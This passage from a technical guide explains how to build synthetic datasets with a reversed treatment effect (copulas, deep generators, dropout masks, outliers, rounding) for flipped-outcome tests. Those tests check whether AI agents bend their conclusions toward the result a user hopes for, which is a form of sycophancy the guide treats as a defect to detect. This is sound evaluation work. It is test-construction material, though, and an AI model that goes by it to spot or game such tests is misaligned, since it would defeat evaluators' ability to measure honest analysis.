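If the experimenter reuses the noise draws for all 2,000 patients, each patient has the same weight, age and treatment in both files. The controls also have the same readings, while treated patients' readings are 12 points higher in the reversed file. Without reuse, this patient's second draw might have been −1.5, giving a reading of 140 in the reversed file. The two files would then differ by chance as well as by the drug's effect.

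Here, pairing gives the same answer as the simple outcome shift, because the two distributions have the same shape. Pairing is more useful for a yes/no outcome. Suppose the program records a treated patient as hospitalized when the outcome rank is above 0.94, which gives a 6% risk. To raise the risk to 10%, the experimenter lowers the cutoff to 0.90. Treated patients who were already hospitalized remain so, and about 40 more, with ranks between the two cutoffs, become hospitalized. If the control risk falls from 10% to 6%, about 40 controls are no longer hospitalized. In total, only about 80 patients change outcome, as with permutation, compared with up to about 300 with fresh noise.

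Pairing does not remove chance error from the comparison between arms. If the draws put treated patients 0.7 points too low, a typical error in a trial of this size, the estimates will be −6.7 in the original file and +5.3 in the reversed one. The experimenter can make them exactly −6 and +6 by subtracting each arm's average score before converting the scores to readings. No agent should see both files, because it could match the rows and find the change in seconds.

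### Specifying the effect separately

The g-null paradox, described earlier, arises when an experimenter specifies the same effect in two incompatible ways. Evans and Didelez avoid it with what they call a *frugal parameterization*, which describes the data in three pieces:

- **The past:** the joint distribution of the covariates and the treatment, including how doctors choose whom to treat.
- **The causal effect:** the distribution that the outcome would have if everyone took the drug, and the one it would have if nobody did.
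- **A dependence measure:** how the outcome relates to the covariates once the treatment is fixed. This can be a copula for continuous variables or a set of odds ratios for discrete ones.

The three pieces together determine the whole joint distribution without overlapping. If a copula or odds ratios describe the dependence, the pieces are also *variation independent*, meaning any valid choice for one is compatible with any valid choice for the others. The experimenter can therefore reverse the causal effect without changing the other two pieces. Some dependence measures lack this property. A regression slope can require more variation in the outcome than the chosen outcome distribution contains, and risk ratios and risk differences can also conflict with the other pieces.

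This solves the earlier problem of reversing a marginal odds ratio, because the experimenter can simply enter its exact inverse as the causal effect.

Confounding arises before treatment, so reversing the result doesn't remove it. Suppose the arms are equal in size but doctors are more likely to treat heavier patients, so that the average score for weight is +0.5 among the treated and −0.5 among controls. If the correlation between weight and the reading is 0.5, this raises the treated arm's average reading by 3.75 points and lowers the control arm's by the same amount.

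| Version | Control mean | Treated mean | Crude difference | True effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 140.25 | 141.75 | +1.5 | −6 |
| Effect reversed | 140.25 | 153.75 | +13.5 | +6 |
| Effect and confounding reversed | 147.75 | 146.25 | −1.5 | +6 |

In the second row, an agent that forgets to adjust for weight still gets the direction of the effect right, whereas in the original data the same mistake makes a helpful drug look slightly harmful. To make the mistake equally serious, the experimenter can also change who got the drug, so that doctors favour lighter patients. The third row is then an exact mirror image of the first.

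The effect to reverse is the causal one, which can differ from the effect estimated directly from confounded data. In one of Evans and Didelez's examples, with two successive treatments, the log odds ratio for the first treatment alone is 1 in the causal distribution but 0.43 in the observed data.

Yes/no columns need an extra assumption because people with the same answer have tied ranks. Sklar's theorem still holds for such columns, but more than one copula fits. In data on 531 German children, Evans and Didelez assumed that sex and parental education each had an underlying hidden, normally distributed score, with a cutoff that determined the recorded answer.

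To produce confounded data, the program first draws patients from a population in which treatment is unrelated to the covariates. It then rejects some at random until the rest show the intended relation between covariates and treatment. With many covariates or strong confounding, it rejects nearly everyone and becomes very slow.

### Patients with repeated visits

Lin, de Vassimon Manela and colleagues (2025), in *Exact Simulation of Longitudinal Data from Marginal Structural Models*, avoid the rejections by generating each patient's history in order of time. Their method handles any number of visits, and the treatment can change at each one. Their example, modelled on a real study, concerns iron supplements in pregnancy. Iron raises a woman's haemoglobin, doctors at later visits are more likely to prescribe iron when haemoglobin is low, and the outcome is anaemia at delivery. The program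 works as follows:

1. At each visit, one random draw determines the woman's haemoglobin given her history, and another determines whether she gets iron.
2. At delivery, a further draw gives the rank of her outcome among women with the same haemoglobin history.
3. The program converts this to a rank among all women who might have had the same treatments. It does so by passing the rank through one copula for each visit, starting with the last.
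4. It looks up the final rank in the outcome distribution that the experimenter chose for those treatments.

Only step 4 uses the experimenter's chosen effect, so keeping all the random draws and changing the outcome distribution gives paired histories, as in the blood-pressure example.

Lin and colleagues checked that suitable analyses recover the effect. In 400 simulated datasets of 2,000 women each, where iron had no effect on anaemia, an analysis with inverse probability weights found a significant effect in 7% to 10% of datasets, depending on how it calculated the standard errors. An unweighted analysis did so in 99.5%, so a dataset of this kind can be used to tell careful agents from careless ones.

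However, the pieces are independent only mathematically, and changing one alone can make the data medically inconsistent. If the experimenter changes step 4 so that iron causes anaemia, step 1 still has iron raising haemoglobin. Anaemia is a shortage of haemoglobin, so the experimenter has to reverse the haemoglobin response too. That changes who gets treated, because women on iron now have lower haemoglobin and so receive more iron at later visits. The two files will no longer match patient by patient after the first few visits, even with shared noise.

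The method also covers survival times. Patients who survive the first year are usually healthier than the starting group, so a person's rank among the survivors differs from their rank at the start. Lin and colleagues derive formulas that update the ranks after each interval.

### Learning the copula from data

A Gaussian copula may be too simple for a real dataset. *Marginal Causal Flows for Validation and Inference* (de Vassimon Manela, Battaglia and Evans, 2024) replaces it with a *normalizing flow*, a neural network that learns a reversible transformation between plain random numbers and realistic data. Its model, the Frugal Flow, learns the dependence between the outcome and the covariates but produces the outcome as a rank. The user can convert that rank into a value from any distribution, including one for a yes/no outcome with a chosen risk difference, risk ratio or odds ratio.

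They trained the model on two real datasets, one about a job programme and the other about retirement savings, and set the treatment effect to 1,000 dollars. For each dataset they generated 50 tables of 1,000 people. When the tables had no confounding, all ten analysis methods they tried gave unbiased estimates. They also simulated an unrecorded confounder by making the treatment's rank depend on the outcome's rank, which biased every method. An experimenter could use such tables to test whether an agent gives hidden confounding equal weight whichever way the result points.

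Frugal Flows need a lot of tuning and work better with large datasets. They handle discrete columns by spreading tied values out at random, which makes them less suitable for categories with no natural order, such as blood group. The user sets the exact effect for the distribution, but the effect in a single table of 1,000 people will still differ from it by chance.

### Tail dependence and vine copulas

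Gaussian copulas also lose *tail dependence*, the tendency of extreme values to occur together. If weight and blood pressure have a correlation of 0.5, a patient in the top 10% for weight has a 32% chance of being in the top 10% for blood pressure. For the top 1%, the chance falls to about 13%, and it approaches zero as the cutoff rises. Real patient data often don't follow this pattern, because a patient in crisis may have several extreme readings at once.

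A t-copula, which takes its dependence from the heavier-tailed t-distribution, keeps this pattern. Lin and colleagues used one with five degrees of freedom and a correlation of −0.5 so that severely low haemoglobin and anaemia would occur together more often. At that strength of correlation, the chance levels off at about 21%.

A single t-copula uses one parameter to set how heavy all the tails are. *Vine copulas* are more flexible because they build the dependence from pairs of variables, and the copula for each pair can have its own shape. In the trial, one copula could link age and blood pressure, a second blood pressure and hospital costs, and a third age and costs among patients with the same blood pressure. To reverse an effect, the experimenter generates the outcome last and changes its distribution, as in the iron example.

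A full vine needs one pair copula for every pair of columns, so a table with 20 columns needs 190 and one with 500 columns needs 124,750. *TVineSynth* (2025) uses a truncated vine, which models the first layers of pairs and treats the remaining relations as independent, but still describes the computation as difficult above 500 dimensions. Truncation can erase a weak relation, such as a small difference in the drug's effect between men and women.

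### Column-by-column synthesis

Statistical agencies often use a different approach, available in the R package synthpop. *SoK* (2026) explains that the package generates one column at a time, predicting each from the columns before it. By default it uses decision trees. A tree for blood pressure might first split patients by age, then by weight, until each branch ends in a small group of similar patients. To generate a new patient's reading, the program follows the branches to the matching group and picks a real reading from it at random. The values therefore look natural, and the method preserves curved relations between columns.

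Like other flexible models, the trees have no treatment coefficient to reverse. The experimenter can instead simulate the outcome from a separate model, or run treated patients through the outcome tree as controls and controls as treated patients. This swap reverses whatever effect the tree has found.

But a tree may not capture all of it. Suppose the tree for hospital admissions splits on the drug among older patients, where the drug lowers the risk from 13% to 8%, but not among younger ones, where it lowers the risk from 7% to 4%. The tree then gives all younger patients a risk of 5.5%, and the average effect shrinks from −4 to −2.5 percentage points. Rare groups can also disappear when the tree merges them with larger neighbouring groups.

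The order of the columns also matters. *Beyond the Trade-off Curve* (2025) ran synthpop with its default settings, which generate columns in the order they appear in the file. If the outcome comes before the treatment, the program generates admissions without using the treatment column, then predicts treatment from admissions. The experimenter should put the outcome last, after everything that influences it.

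### Deep generative models and lost effects

Deep generative models learn all the columns at once. The best-known ones work in different ways:

- **CTGAN** trains two neural networks against each other. One generates rows and the other tries to tell them from real rows.
- **TVAE** compresses each row into a few numbers and learns to rebuild it. New rows come from random values of those numbers.
- **TabDDPM** is a diffusion model. It adds noise to real rows in small steps and learns to reverse the process.
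- **GReaT** writes each row as text and fine-tunes a language model to produce more.

*SoK* reports that CTGAN often struggles when most columns are continuous, and that TVAE trains more reliably but may under-represent rare kinds of patient. *RAPID* adds that deep models need large datasets and careful tuning. The main drawback for someone who wants to reverse an effect is that none of these models has a setting for that effect. It is somewhere in the network's weights, and it may be wrong even when the table looks right.

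Xu (2026), in *Generative Synthetic Data for Causal Inference*, explains why. When a model predicts outcomes, its average squared error, beyond unavoidable noise, is the average over patients of

(error in the expected outcome)² + e(1 − e) × (error in the treatment effect)²,

where e is the propensity score. Suppose a model of the trial ignores the drug and predicts 141 for everyone. Its treatment effect is wrong by 6 points, which adds 0.25 × 36 = 9 to the squared error. The natural variation in blood pressure already contributes 225, so losing the entire effect makes the predictions only 4% worse. If a tenth of patients took the drug, the figure would be about 1.4%. In a model that generates all the columns, the outcome is also just one column among many, which gives the model even less reason to get the effect right.

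In Xu's main simulation, the true effect was 0.42. For tables from a GAN, the family of models that includes CTGAN, a weighted estimate had a typical error (root mean squared error) of 0.43, as large as the effect. For tables from a language model, the error was 0.07. When Xu used the generators only for the covariates and produced treatments and outcomes from separate models, the errors fell to about 0.11 for the GAN and 0.02 for the language model. However, when the treatment effect was simple, the language model on its own sometimes did better than this combination.

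Xu's hybrid suits a reversal well because the experimenter can reverse the effect in the outcome model and use the same synthetic covariates in both files. But for a continuous outcome such as blood pressure, the published algorithm records the model's prediction without noise. Everyone with the same covariates and treatment would have the same blood pressure, and an agent would find that a flexible model fits the data perfectly. The experimenter has to add noise, which can be the same in both files.

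In *Beyond Distributional Fidelity*, Tao, He and colleagues (2026) compared three deep generators. They trained ten copies of each on the same data, drew ten tables from each copy and estimated the treatment effect in every table. CTGAN severely distorted the effect, TVAE distorted it less, and TabDDPM came closest but was still consistently off.

They also prove that generated data can closely match the original and still give the wrong treatment effect. Suppose 1% of people take a drug that does nothing in one world and raises the blood pressure of everyone who takes it by 50 points in another. The probability of any event differs by at most one percentage point between the two worlds, because 99% of people are untreated in both. A generator could therefore produce data with the wrong effect and still score well on overall similarity. The proof matters less for a trial in which half the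 patients take the drug, but it applies to rare treatments and to small subgroups in which few people were treated.

Their remedy is to penalize the generator during training whenever the estimated effect in its tables departs from the original. An experimenter could in principle penalize departures from the reversed effect instead, but the rest of the training would pull the model back towards the real data, so the resulting effect would fall between the two. It is simpler to reverse the effect in the real data first and train a second generator on the altered file, although the two generators may distort their effects by different amounts.

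Deep models have trouble with extremes too. *TailBooster* (2026) describes a "well-documented tail blindspot" in tabular generators and corrects it using extreme value theory, the statistics of rare large values. *Simulation of Multivariate Extremes* (2025) presents a GAN built to simulate extremes, and its performance relative to other methods seems to improve as the number of variables grows. Such models are worth the effort only if the study is about extremes, such as dangerous spikes in blood pressure.

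An agent may also recognize the output as synthetic. In *LLM-as-a-Discriminator*, Slokom, Slokom and Kante (2026) showed 20-row samples of census data to Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small Google model from 2025. In one dataset, with 11 or 12 trials per condition, it correctly classified every sample from CTGAN, TVAE and the original. In a second dataset, adding summary statistics made it classify all the CTGAN tables as real. An older Llama model couldn't distinguish real from synthetic samples in either dataset. The samples are small, but the results are a good reason to regenerate the original with the same model used for the reversed dataset.

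### Broken rules between columns

Many columns obey strict rules. A patient's change in blood pressure equals the final reading minus the first, a hospital discharge can't come before the admission, and each postcode belongs to one region. *Constraint-Aware Synthetic Tabular Data Generation via Inter-Column Constraint Discovery with LLM Agents* (Zhao, Guan and Liu, 2026) measures how often four generators break such rules, using seven public datasets.

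| Generator | Rows breaking a logical rule | Fit to equations (1 is perfect) | Distance from the allowed range (0 is perfect) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian copula | 36.4% | 0.12 | 0.44 |
| CTGAN | 19.0% | −0.97 | 0.30 |
| TVAE | 19.0% | 0.45 | 0.11 |
| TabDDPM | 3.1% | 0.45 | 2.23 |

No generator was best at everything. TabDDPM rarely broke logical rules but strayed furthest outside the allowed ranges. All of them did poorly on equations. In every dataset that had equations, at least 98% of rows on average broke one, which an agent would notice immediately if it subtracted one column from another.

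Zhao and colleagues repair the table after it is generated. A language model proposes rules, and a program tests each one on the real data and returns any counterexamples so the model can revise the rule. When GPT-5.6 Luna proposed logical rules in a single attempt, they caught 44% of violations in held-out data, compared with 97% after testing and revision. The program then fixes violations of logical rules first, equations second and inequalities last, which removed every measured violation. When the researchers fixed inequalities before equations in a basketball dataset, violations remained in 24 of 36 runs.

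For a reversed dataset, it is often easier to generate only the basic columns and calculate the others from them. If the data need repairs, the experimenter should re-estimate the treatment effect afterwards. Zhao and colleagues checked that repairs mostly preserved predictions and the distributions of single columns, but a repair that changes blood-pressure readings could also change the difference between the arms.

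### Hybrids with language models

Language models can generate plausible patient details, which helps with free text and complicated records. *Amalgam* (Kapenekakis, Thomsen and colleagues, 2026) combines a language model with a statistical model. The statistical model draws a few key values, such as age and sex. The program then finds similar real patients, and the language model writes a complete record that fits the key values and resembles those patients.

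The hybrid's records looked more lifelike than those from a purely statistical method, but they preserved the relations between columns less well, scoring 0.40 against 0.60 on a measure where 1 is a perfect match. The hybrid took almost eight and a half hours to generate 2,000 records of hospital admissions, while the statistical method took three seconds to generate a table as large as the original, with about 180,000 entries.

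This design is risky for a reversal. The similar patients come from the original data, so they show the language model the original effect. If a value would make a patient unrealistic, the prompt also instructs the model to "adjust it slightly for realism". A model that has learned that blood-pressure drugs work might lower the readings of treated patients, weakening the reversed effect. The original file would need no such corrections, so the effects in the two versions would differ in size.

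*CasualSynth* (2026) gives the language model a smaller role. A causal model calculates all the values, the language model only turns them into text, and a separate program checks the text and corrects any violations. It is designed this way because language models can recall familiar causal relations but struggle with novel or counter-intuitive ones, such as a drug that does the opposite of what it should. An experimenter who wants to add doctors' notes to the trial could generate both blood-pressure readings for the patient above, 150 and 162, with shared noise and ask the language model for a note about each. The checking program can then confirm that each note gives the right number and doesn't call 162 an improvement.

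## Keeping missing values, outliers and rounding realistic

Real files have gaps, extreme values and readings that end in 0 more often than chance would produce. A rebuilt file without these features looks manufactured. Copying them unchanged can also make the file unrealistic, because some depend on the outcome that the experimenter has reversed.

### Why values are missing

A *mask* is a grid that marks each cell of a table as present or missing. Whether the experimenter can reuse the original mask depends on why the values are missing. *Incorporating Missingness in a Framework for Generating Realistic Synthetic Randomized Controlled Trial* (Petrakos, Moodie and Savy, 2025) sets out the three standard cases. Let R be 1 if the file has a patient's outcome Y and 0 if it doesn't, and let X be the covariates and A the treatment.

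- **Missing completely at random:** P(R = 1 | X, A, Y) = P(R = 1). The gaps have nothing to do with the patients, as when a laboratory drops a tray of samples.
- **Missing at random:** P(R = 1 | X, A, Y) = P(R = 1 | X, A). Despite the name, the gaps follow a pattern, but recorded columns fully account for it. Older patients may find it harder to travel to the final visit, for example.
- **Missing not at random:** the chance of a gap depends on the missing value itself, even among patients with the same recorded columns. Patients whose blood pressure stays high may give up on the trial.

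The experimenter can copy the original mask of missing values when they are missing completely at random, but *Calculating the Expected Value of Sample Information accounting for missing data* (2026) calls that case unrealistic, because people's characteristics nearly always affect whether their data are missing. When values are missing at random, the experimenter can copy the mask as long as the columns that determine the gaps haven't changed. Age is the same in a reversed dataset, so gaps due to age can stay where they are. A blood-pressure reading from halfway through the trial will usually reverse along with the final one, so if high midway readings led people to drop out, the mask has to change too.

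When values are missing not at random, the experimenter always needs a new mask and can't tell from the data what rule to use. Petrakos and colleagues left this case out of their experiments because it requires strong assumptions that are often untestable.

### When dropout has to change sides

In the invented trial, 8% of controls and 5% of treated patients dropped out. A single rule could explain both figures if it gave patients whose final pressure would be above 160 a 44% chance of dropping out and everyone else a 2% chance. If the means of 144 and 138 include the dropouts, about 14% of controls and 7% of treated patients are above 160, and the rule gives dropout rates of 8% and 5%.

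Now suppose the experimenter reverses the effect with a centred shift, so that controls average 138 and treated patients 144.

| Version | Dropout, control | Dropout, treated | Mean of remaining controls | Mean of remaining treated | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8% | 5% | 142.5 | 137.1 | −5.4 |
| Reversed, mask copied | 8% | 5% | 136.5 | 143.1 | +6.6 |
| Reversed, rule applied again | 5% | 8% | 137.1 | 142.5 | +5.4 |

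Dropout removes high readings from both arms, but in the original it removes more from the control arm, which hides part of the drug's benefit. With a copied mask, the same imbalance exaggerates the harm. The gap between 5.4 and 6.6 is almost twice the standard error of the difference (about 0.7), so an agent would have good reason to find the reversed result more convincing.

A copied mask can also weaken the reversed effect. Suppose side effects raised dropout to 8% in the treated arm, compared with 5% among controls, and dropouts in both arms had blood pressures about 18 points above average. The original estimate would then be −6.6, and the reversed one with a copied mask would be +5.4. The experimenter has to choose between realistic dropout and effects of equal size. The drug presumably still has its side effects, so dropout should stay higher in the treated arm, but this makes the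 reversed effect weaker than the original.

The pattern of missing data also depends on how the result is reversed. Swapping the arm labels keeps each patient's missing values with that patient, so dropout switches arms too. An uncentred shift leaves the control mean at 144 and raises the treated mean to 150. A quarter of the treated arm is then above 160, and 13% of the arm drops out under the same rule. The reversed trial therefore lacks about 206 final readings instead of 130, and an agent can fairly object to that.

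If the experimenter simulates new outcomes but copies the original pattern of missing values, the dropouts' hidden pressures will be no higher than anyone else's. An agent can't see those pressures, but it can see the admissions column, which is complete. If a quarter of the control dropouts were admitted to hospital in the original data and only 6% in the reversed version, dropout will look worrying only in the original. The model used to generate new admissions should therefore include dropout as a predictor.

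A new pattern of missing values also requires readings in some cells that were empty before. If control dropout falls from 80 patients to 50, at least 30 controls need a final reading that was never taken. Before reversing the effect, the experimenter should fill in all the missing readings with a model based on the recorded columns. If the assumed dropout rule makes patients with high blood pressure more likely to leave, the filled-in readings should be higher than those of similar patients who stayed.

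### Generating the gaps

Petrakos and colleagues fit a logistic model to predict whether each value is present, generate a complete synthetic dataset, and then randomly delete values with the predicted probabilities. They tested this on 1,342 participants in an HIV trial, after deleting 10%, 25% or 50% of some columns by known rules. Discarding every incomplete patient before fitting the generator, a common shortcut, reproduced the distributions worst and, in the main scenario, gave treatment effects furthest from the real one. Weighting the complete patients or filling in the missing values several times worked better, but weighting did poorly on the treatment effect when patients who left never came back, as is usual with dropout.

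When reversing a result, the experimenter should check which variables predict dropout in the model. If midway blood pressure predicts it and the drug coefficient is close to zero, the new pressures will shift dropout to the other arm without further changes. A large drug coefficient suggests another cause, such as side effects, and the experimenter will need to decide separately how to handle it.

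Gaps often occur together, because a patient who misses a visit loses every measurement from that visit. Schouten, Lugtig and Vink (2018), in *Generating missing values for simulation purposes*, call the deletion of values from a complete dataset *amputation*, and developed a procedure that deletes several columns at once:

1. Choose the patterns of missing columns. In the trial, one pattern could be a missed final visit, with both pressure and weight missing, and another a lost blood sample.
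2. Divide the patients at random into candidates for each pattern, for example two thirds and one third.
3. Give each candidate a score, w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + w_m y_m, where the y's are the patient's values and the w's are weights that the experimenter chooses.
4. Convert the score into a probability with a logistic curve. There are four curves, which make gaps most likely for high, low, average or extreme scores.
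5. Use that probability to decide at random whether the candidate's values disappear.

The weights determine the kind of missingness. If they are all zero, values are missing completely at random. If only columns that stay complete have nonzero weights, values are missing at random, and if a column that loses values has one, its values are missing not at random. To imitate dropout in the trial, the experimenter could put a weight on final pressure and none on treatment. With the standard curve for high scores and 6.5% dropout overall, whichever arm has higher pressures would lose roughly 7.5% of its patients and the other arm 5.5%. A steeper curve would bring the figures closer to 8% and 5%.

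Schouten and colleagues show why deleting values one column at a time is risky. They wanted half the rows to lose values in two columns together, but deleting from each column separately at a 50% rate did this in only 29% of rows. With three columns, the share was 19%. Raising the deletion rates to compensate gave the right share for two columns but removed too many high values. When the columns were correlated at 0.8, the average of the remaining values was 0.37 standard deviations too low, compared with 0.33 when values were deleted from both columns jointly.

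The procedure is available in R as the function `ampute`, and *A mapping from R-function ampute to pyampute* describes a Python version. *MissMecha* (Zhou, Bouadjenek and Aryal, 2025) presents another Python package, which can estimate its settings from one dataset and apply them to another. This suits a reversal because the experimenter can estimate a cutoff such as 160 from the original data and use it in both files. If the cutoff were estimated separately for each file, it could change with the outcome.

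Data from wearable devices need whole stretches of missing values, because scattered single gaps would look unrealistic. *Imputing Missing Data in Longitudinal Life-Logging Athlete Data* (2026) simulates such stretches to represent times when an athlete wasn't wearing the device.

### Outliers

Carrying over each patient's residual keeps every outlier with the patient it came from, so it still fits that patient's other columns. Drawing new residuals from a heavy-tailed distribution puts outliers in new places, and some may be impossible. For example, with a t-distribution that has three degrees of freedom, scaled to the trial's standard deviation of 15, a file of 2,000 blood pressure readings would contain on average nearly one that is more than 150 points from its arm's mean, and a reading that far below the mean would be negative.

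Extreme rows that are copied unchanged still contain the original result, and in a small dataset one of them can be enough to restore the original sign. For example, a pilot study of hospital costs might have ten patients in each arm. Every treated patient costs $2,000. Nine controls cost $3,000 each, and one, after a long stay, costs $43,000.

| Version | Difference, all 20 patients | Difference without the extreme patient |
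|---|---|---|
| Original | −$5,000 | −$1,000 |
| Typical costs exchanged, extreme row copied | −$3,100 | +$1,000 |
| $10,000 added to every treated patient | +$5,000 | +$9,000 |
| Labels swapped | +$5,000 | +$1,000 |

In the second version, an agent comparing the averages will still conclude that the drug saves money. The third version keeps every residual and has the right average effect, but the extreme patient now reduces the estimated harm by almost half, whereas in the original data that patient accounts for most of the effect. Only the label swap exactly reverses the effect both with and without that patient.

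Removing a few rows can reverse a result even in a large dataset. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, looked for the smallest set of rows whose removal would overturn a published finding. In a trial of small loans in Mexico, the estimated effect on household profit was −4.5, and removing one household out of 16,561 changed it to +0.4. In a study of cash payments, very high values had already been removed, but removing three more households still changed whether some results were statistically significant.

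They found that this fragility depends on how large the effect is relative to the noise, and can arise without obvious outliers. An agent may run the same kind of check, so the two versions should be about equally fragile. In the invented trial, turning the benefit into harm requires removing 43 hospitalized controls. If the arms are exchanged, turning the harm into benefit requires removing 43 hospitalized treated patients.

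Exclusion rules should also remove about as many patients from one version as from the other. Suppose the methods section excludes final pressures above 180. If readings are normally distributed and we ignore dropout, this rule removes about 11 people from the original data. After an uncentred shift it removes about 31, because treated patients now average 150. An agent that follows the rule will then appear to discard more data when the treatment is found to be harmful. After a centred shift, the rule again removes about 11 people, but the counts for the two arms are swapped. A rule based on distance from each arm's own average removes the same people after either kind of shift.

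### Rounding, limits and typing errors

Suppose a third of the nurses in the trial round blood pressure to the nearest 10 and the rest record it exactly. About 40% of readings will then end in 0, instead of 10%. If the experimenter adds 12 points to every treated patient, readings of 140 become 152. Treated readings now cluster on numbers ending in 2 and control readings on numbers ending in 0, so a count of final digits reveals the change.

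To fix this, the experimenter undoes the rounding before the shift and repeats it afterwards. For example, the experimenter replaces a rounded 140 with a random value between 135 and 145, adds 12, and rounds to the nearest 10 again. The result is 150 four times out of five and 160 otherwise, so the average increase is still 12. Because some readings of 140 are exact, the experimenter should do this for only about five in six of the readings that end in 0. If the file identifies the nurse or clinic, the same nurses or clinics should round their readings in both versions.

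How much rounding is realistic depends on how the numbers were collected. *Truth and memory* (2013) describes a study in which smokers' recollections of their daily cigarettes clustered at multiples of 10 and 20, while the counts they recorded while smoking barely did. *On the Extent, Correlates, and Consequences of Reporting Bias in Survey Wages* (2024) finds that about 60% of survey respondents rounded their wages to the nearest €500, whereas administrative records showed no such pattern. Rounded values would therefore look odd in payroll data.

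Rounding can depend on the outcome, as dropout can. *Truth and memory* describes an earlier model in which each smoker reports the exact number of cigarettes or rounds it to the nearest 5, 10 or 20, with probabilities that depend on the true count. If heavy smokers round more and the reversed effect makes treated people smoke more, the treated arm should have more rounded values than in the original data.

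Language models are poor at imitating how careless people round numbers. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) reports that some models, when picking numbers up to 30, chose multiples of 10 only 6% as often as chance would predict. An experimenter who asks a model to write plausible readings may therefore get too few round numbers, and this lack has helped to expose fabricated studies, as the next section describes.

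Changed values have to stay within the limits of the scale or instrument. A pain score from 0 to 10 has to remain a whole number in that range. If a blood test can't detect less than 5 units and the laboratory records every lower result as 5, adding 3 to each treated patient's result creates a cluster of 8s that no instrument would produce. The experimenter has to replace the 5s with plausible lower values, add the 3, and then record anything still below 5 as 5. Some laboratories leave results below the limit blank instead, and *One Pipeline, Many Transformers* (2025) simulates this kind of missingness for sensors.

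When a value contains a typing error, the experimenter should shift the correct value and then put the error back. Suppose a clerk entered 138 as 1380. Adding 12 to the entry gives 1392, which no longer looks like a number with an extra zero. The experimenter should instead add 12 to 138 to get 150, then enter 1500. Each arm of the reversed file should have the same kinds of error, at the same rate, as that arm had in the original, or as the opposite arm had if the experimenter swaps everything else between arms.

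### Repeated measurements of one person

Someone with high blood pressure at the first visit usually has fairly high pressure at the last. Shifts preserve this relation, but freshly generated readings may not. Suppose the first and last readings both have a standard deviation of 15 and a correlation of 0.7. The change between them then has a standard deviation of

√(15² + 15² − 2 × 0.7 × 15 × 15) = 11.6.

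If the experimenter generates each patient's two readings independently, the standard deviation of the change rises to 21.2. The average change still differs by 6 points between the two arms of 1,000 patients, but z drops from 11.6 to 6.3. An agent that analyses changes rather than final readings will find much weaker evidence.

Blood pressure readings vary because of lasting differences between people, slow fluctuations that carry over from one visit to the next, and errors in single measurements. The experimenter should generate these three separately, because with only single-measurement errors nobody would have persistently high pressure, and without them each person's readings would look too smooth.

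### An order of operations

The experimenter should create the flaws in roughly the order they would arise in a real study. The table follows one treated patient through both files, using the same random draws in each.

| Step | Original | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Generate the true final pressure | 151.3 | 163.3 |
| 2. Add measurement error, here +2.4 | 153.7 | 165.7 |
| 3. Round, here to the nearest 5 | 155 | 165 |
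| 4. Apply the instrument's upper limit of 220 | 155 | 165 |
| 5. Delete the reading if the patient dropped out | 155 | missing |
| 6. Calculate the change from a first reading of 160 | −5 | missing |

Step 5 applies the earlier dropout rule with a random draw of 0.31. The original pressure is below 160, so the patient would drop out only if the draw were under 0.02, and therefore stays in the trial. The reversed pressure is above 160, which raises the cutoff to 0.44, so the patient drops out. The rule uses the true pressure because that affects how the patient feels. If doctors withdraw patients based on the recorded reading, the rule should use that instead. Typing errors belong between steps 4 and 5, since a clerk types what the instrument displays.

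Doing these steps in a different order leaves traces in the data. Adding measurement error after rounding puts decimals back. In the reversed file, calculating the change before deleting the final reading leaves a change of +5 beside a blank final reading, so an agent can recover the missing 165 by adding 5 to the first reading. In the original file, calculating the change from the true final pressure gives −8.7, which doesn't match the recorded readings.

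The experimenter should also calculate totals, averages and yes/no columns such as "pressure under 140" in the last step. Some questionnaires allow a total score when one answer is missing and others don't, so the experimenter should follow the study's own rule. A derived column filled in by hand may occasionally disagree with its components, in which case the rebuilt files should have about as many disagreements as the source.

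### Built-in noise in the hospital-merger data

Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, give an unusually complete account of how to make noise realistic. They built a dataset of hospital prices to test whether language models' conclusions shift towards what a user hopes to find. It covers six departments at each of 50 hospitals over 60 months, and 18 of the hospitals merge. That would make 18,000 rows, but about 15% of the hospital-department pairs are absent, as if those hospitals didn't offer the service. Allen and Peterson also dropped 3.4% of observations, which left about 14,500, and removed 4.6% of the prices.

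They built each price on a logarithmic scale, where adding 0.08 means an increase of about 8%:

| Component | Size on the log scale |
|---|---|
| Merger effect | +0.08 in cardiology, +0.10 in maternity, +0.07 in the emergency room, zero in the other three departments |
| Lasting differences between hospitals | Standard deviation 0.20 |
| Time trend | About 0.3% a month |
| Seasonal pattern | About 10%, different for each hospital |
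| Autocorrelated errors | Month-to-month correlation of 0.65 for hospitals, 0.50 for departments and 0.40 for single hospital-department pairs |
| Independent errors | Standard deviation 0.10 |
| Permanent shocks | 40 to hospitals, 24 to departments and 6 to all prices, with standard deviations of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02 |

Autocorrelated errors carry over from one month to the next. With a correlation of 0.65, 42% of the effect of an unusually expensive month at a hospital remains two months later, and about 8% remains after six, so an analyst who treats the months as independent will be too confident. A permanent shock, such as a hospital raising all its prices by 4% at about the time of its merger, looks like half the effect in cardiology.

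The merger effects also build up gradually, and hospitals join over up to 12 months. The average effect across all departments reaches 4.17% by the end, but a standard regression that pools the whole period gives 1.8%. The reversed data should keep this timing, so the same regression should give about −1.8%.

An experimenter could reverse the merger data by changing the signs of the three department effects. If all the random draws stayed the same, chance differences would keep their direction, as with the paired blood-pressure files. Changing the signs of the random errors and shocks as well would reverse those differences. This is legitimate if the errors and shocks are symmetric around zero, because the opposite draws were equally likely.

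The experimenter also has to decide which values should be missing. If the original gaps come from reporting errors unrelated to price, the experimenter can leave the same entries blank. If hospitals close departments when prices fall, the reversed version should have more missing departments among the merged hospitals, where prices now fall.

Allen and Peterson made a second version in which hospitals became shops and prices became revenue. They multiplied each price by 100 and added the logarithm of 100 to the column of log prices, so the two columns still agreed. Even a simple change like this can leave a telltale artifact, because if the original prices were in whole dollars, every revenue figure would end in two zeros.

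## Checking a reversed dataset before use

A rebuilt file can have exactly the right effect and still ruin a flipped-outcome test. The experimenter should start with the easiest checks, which only involve running code, and leave trial runs with agents until last.

### Running the study's own code

The study's script should first run on the original data, because a published answer doesn't always follow from the files that come with it. Zhang and Li found 22 benchmark questions that a single statistic could decide, but had to drop four because the original data didn't support the benchmark's answer. If such a study were reversed, neither version of the data would support the published answer.

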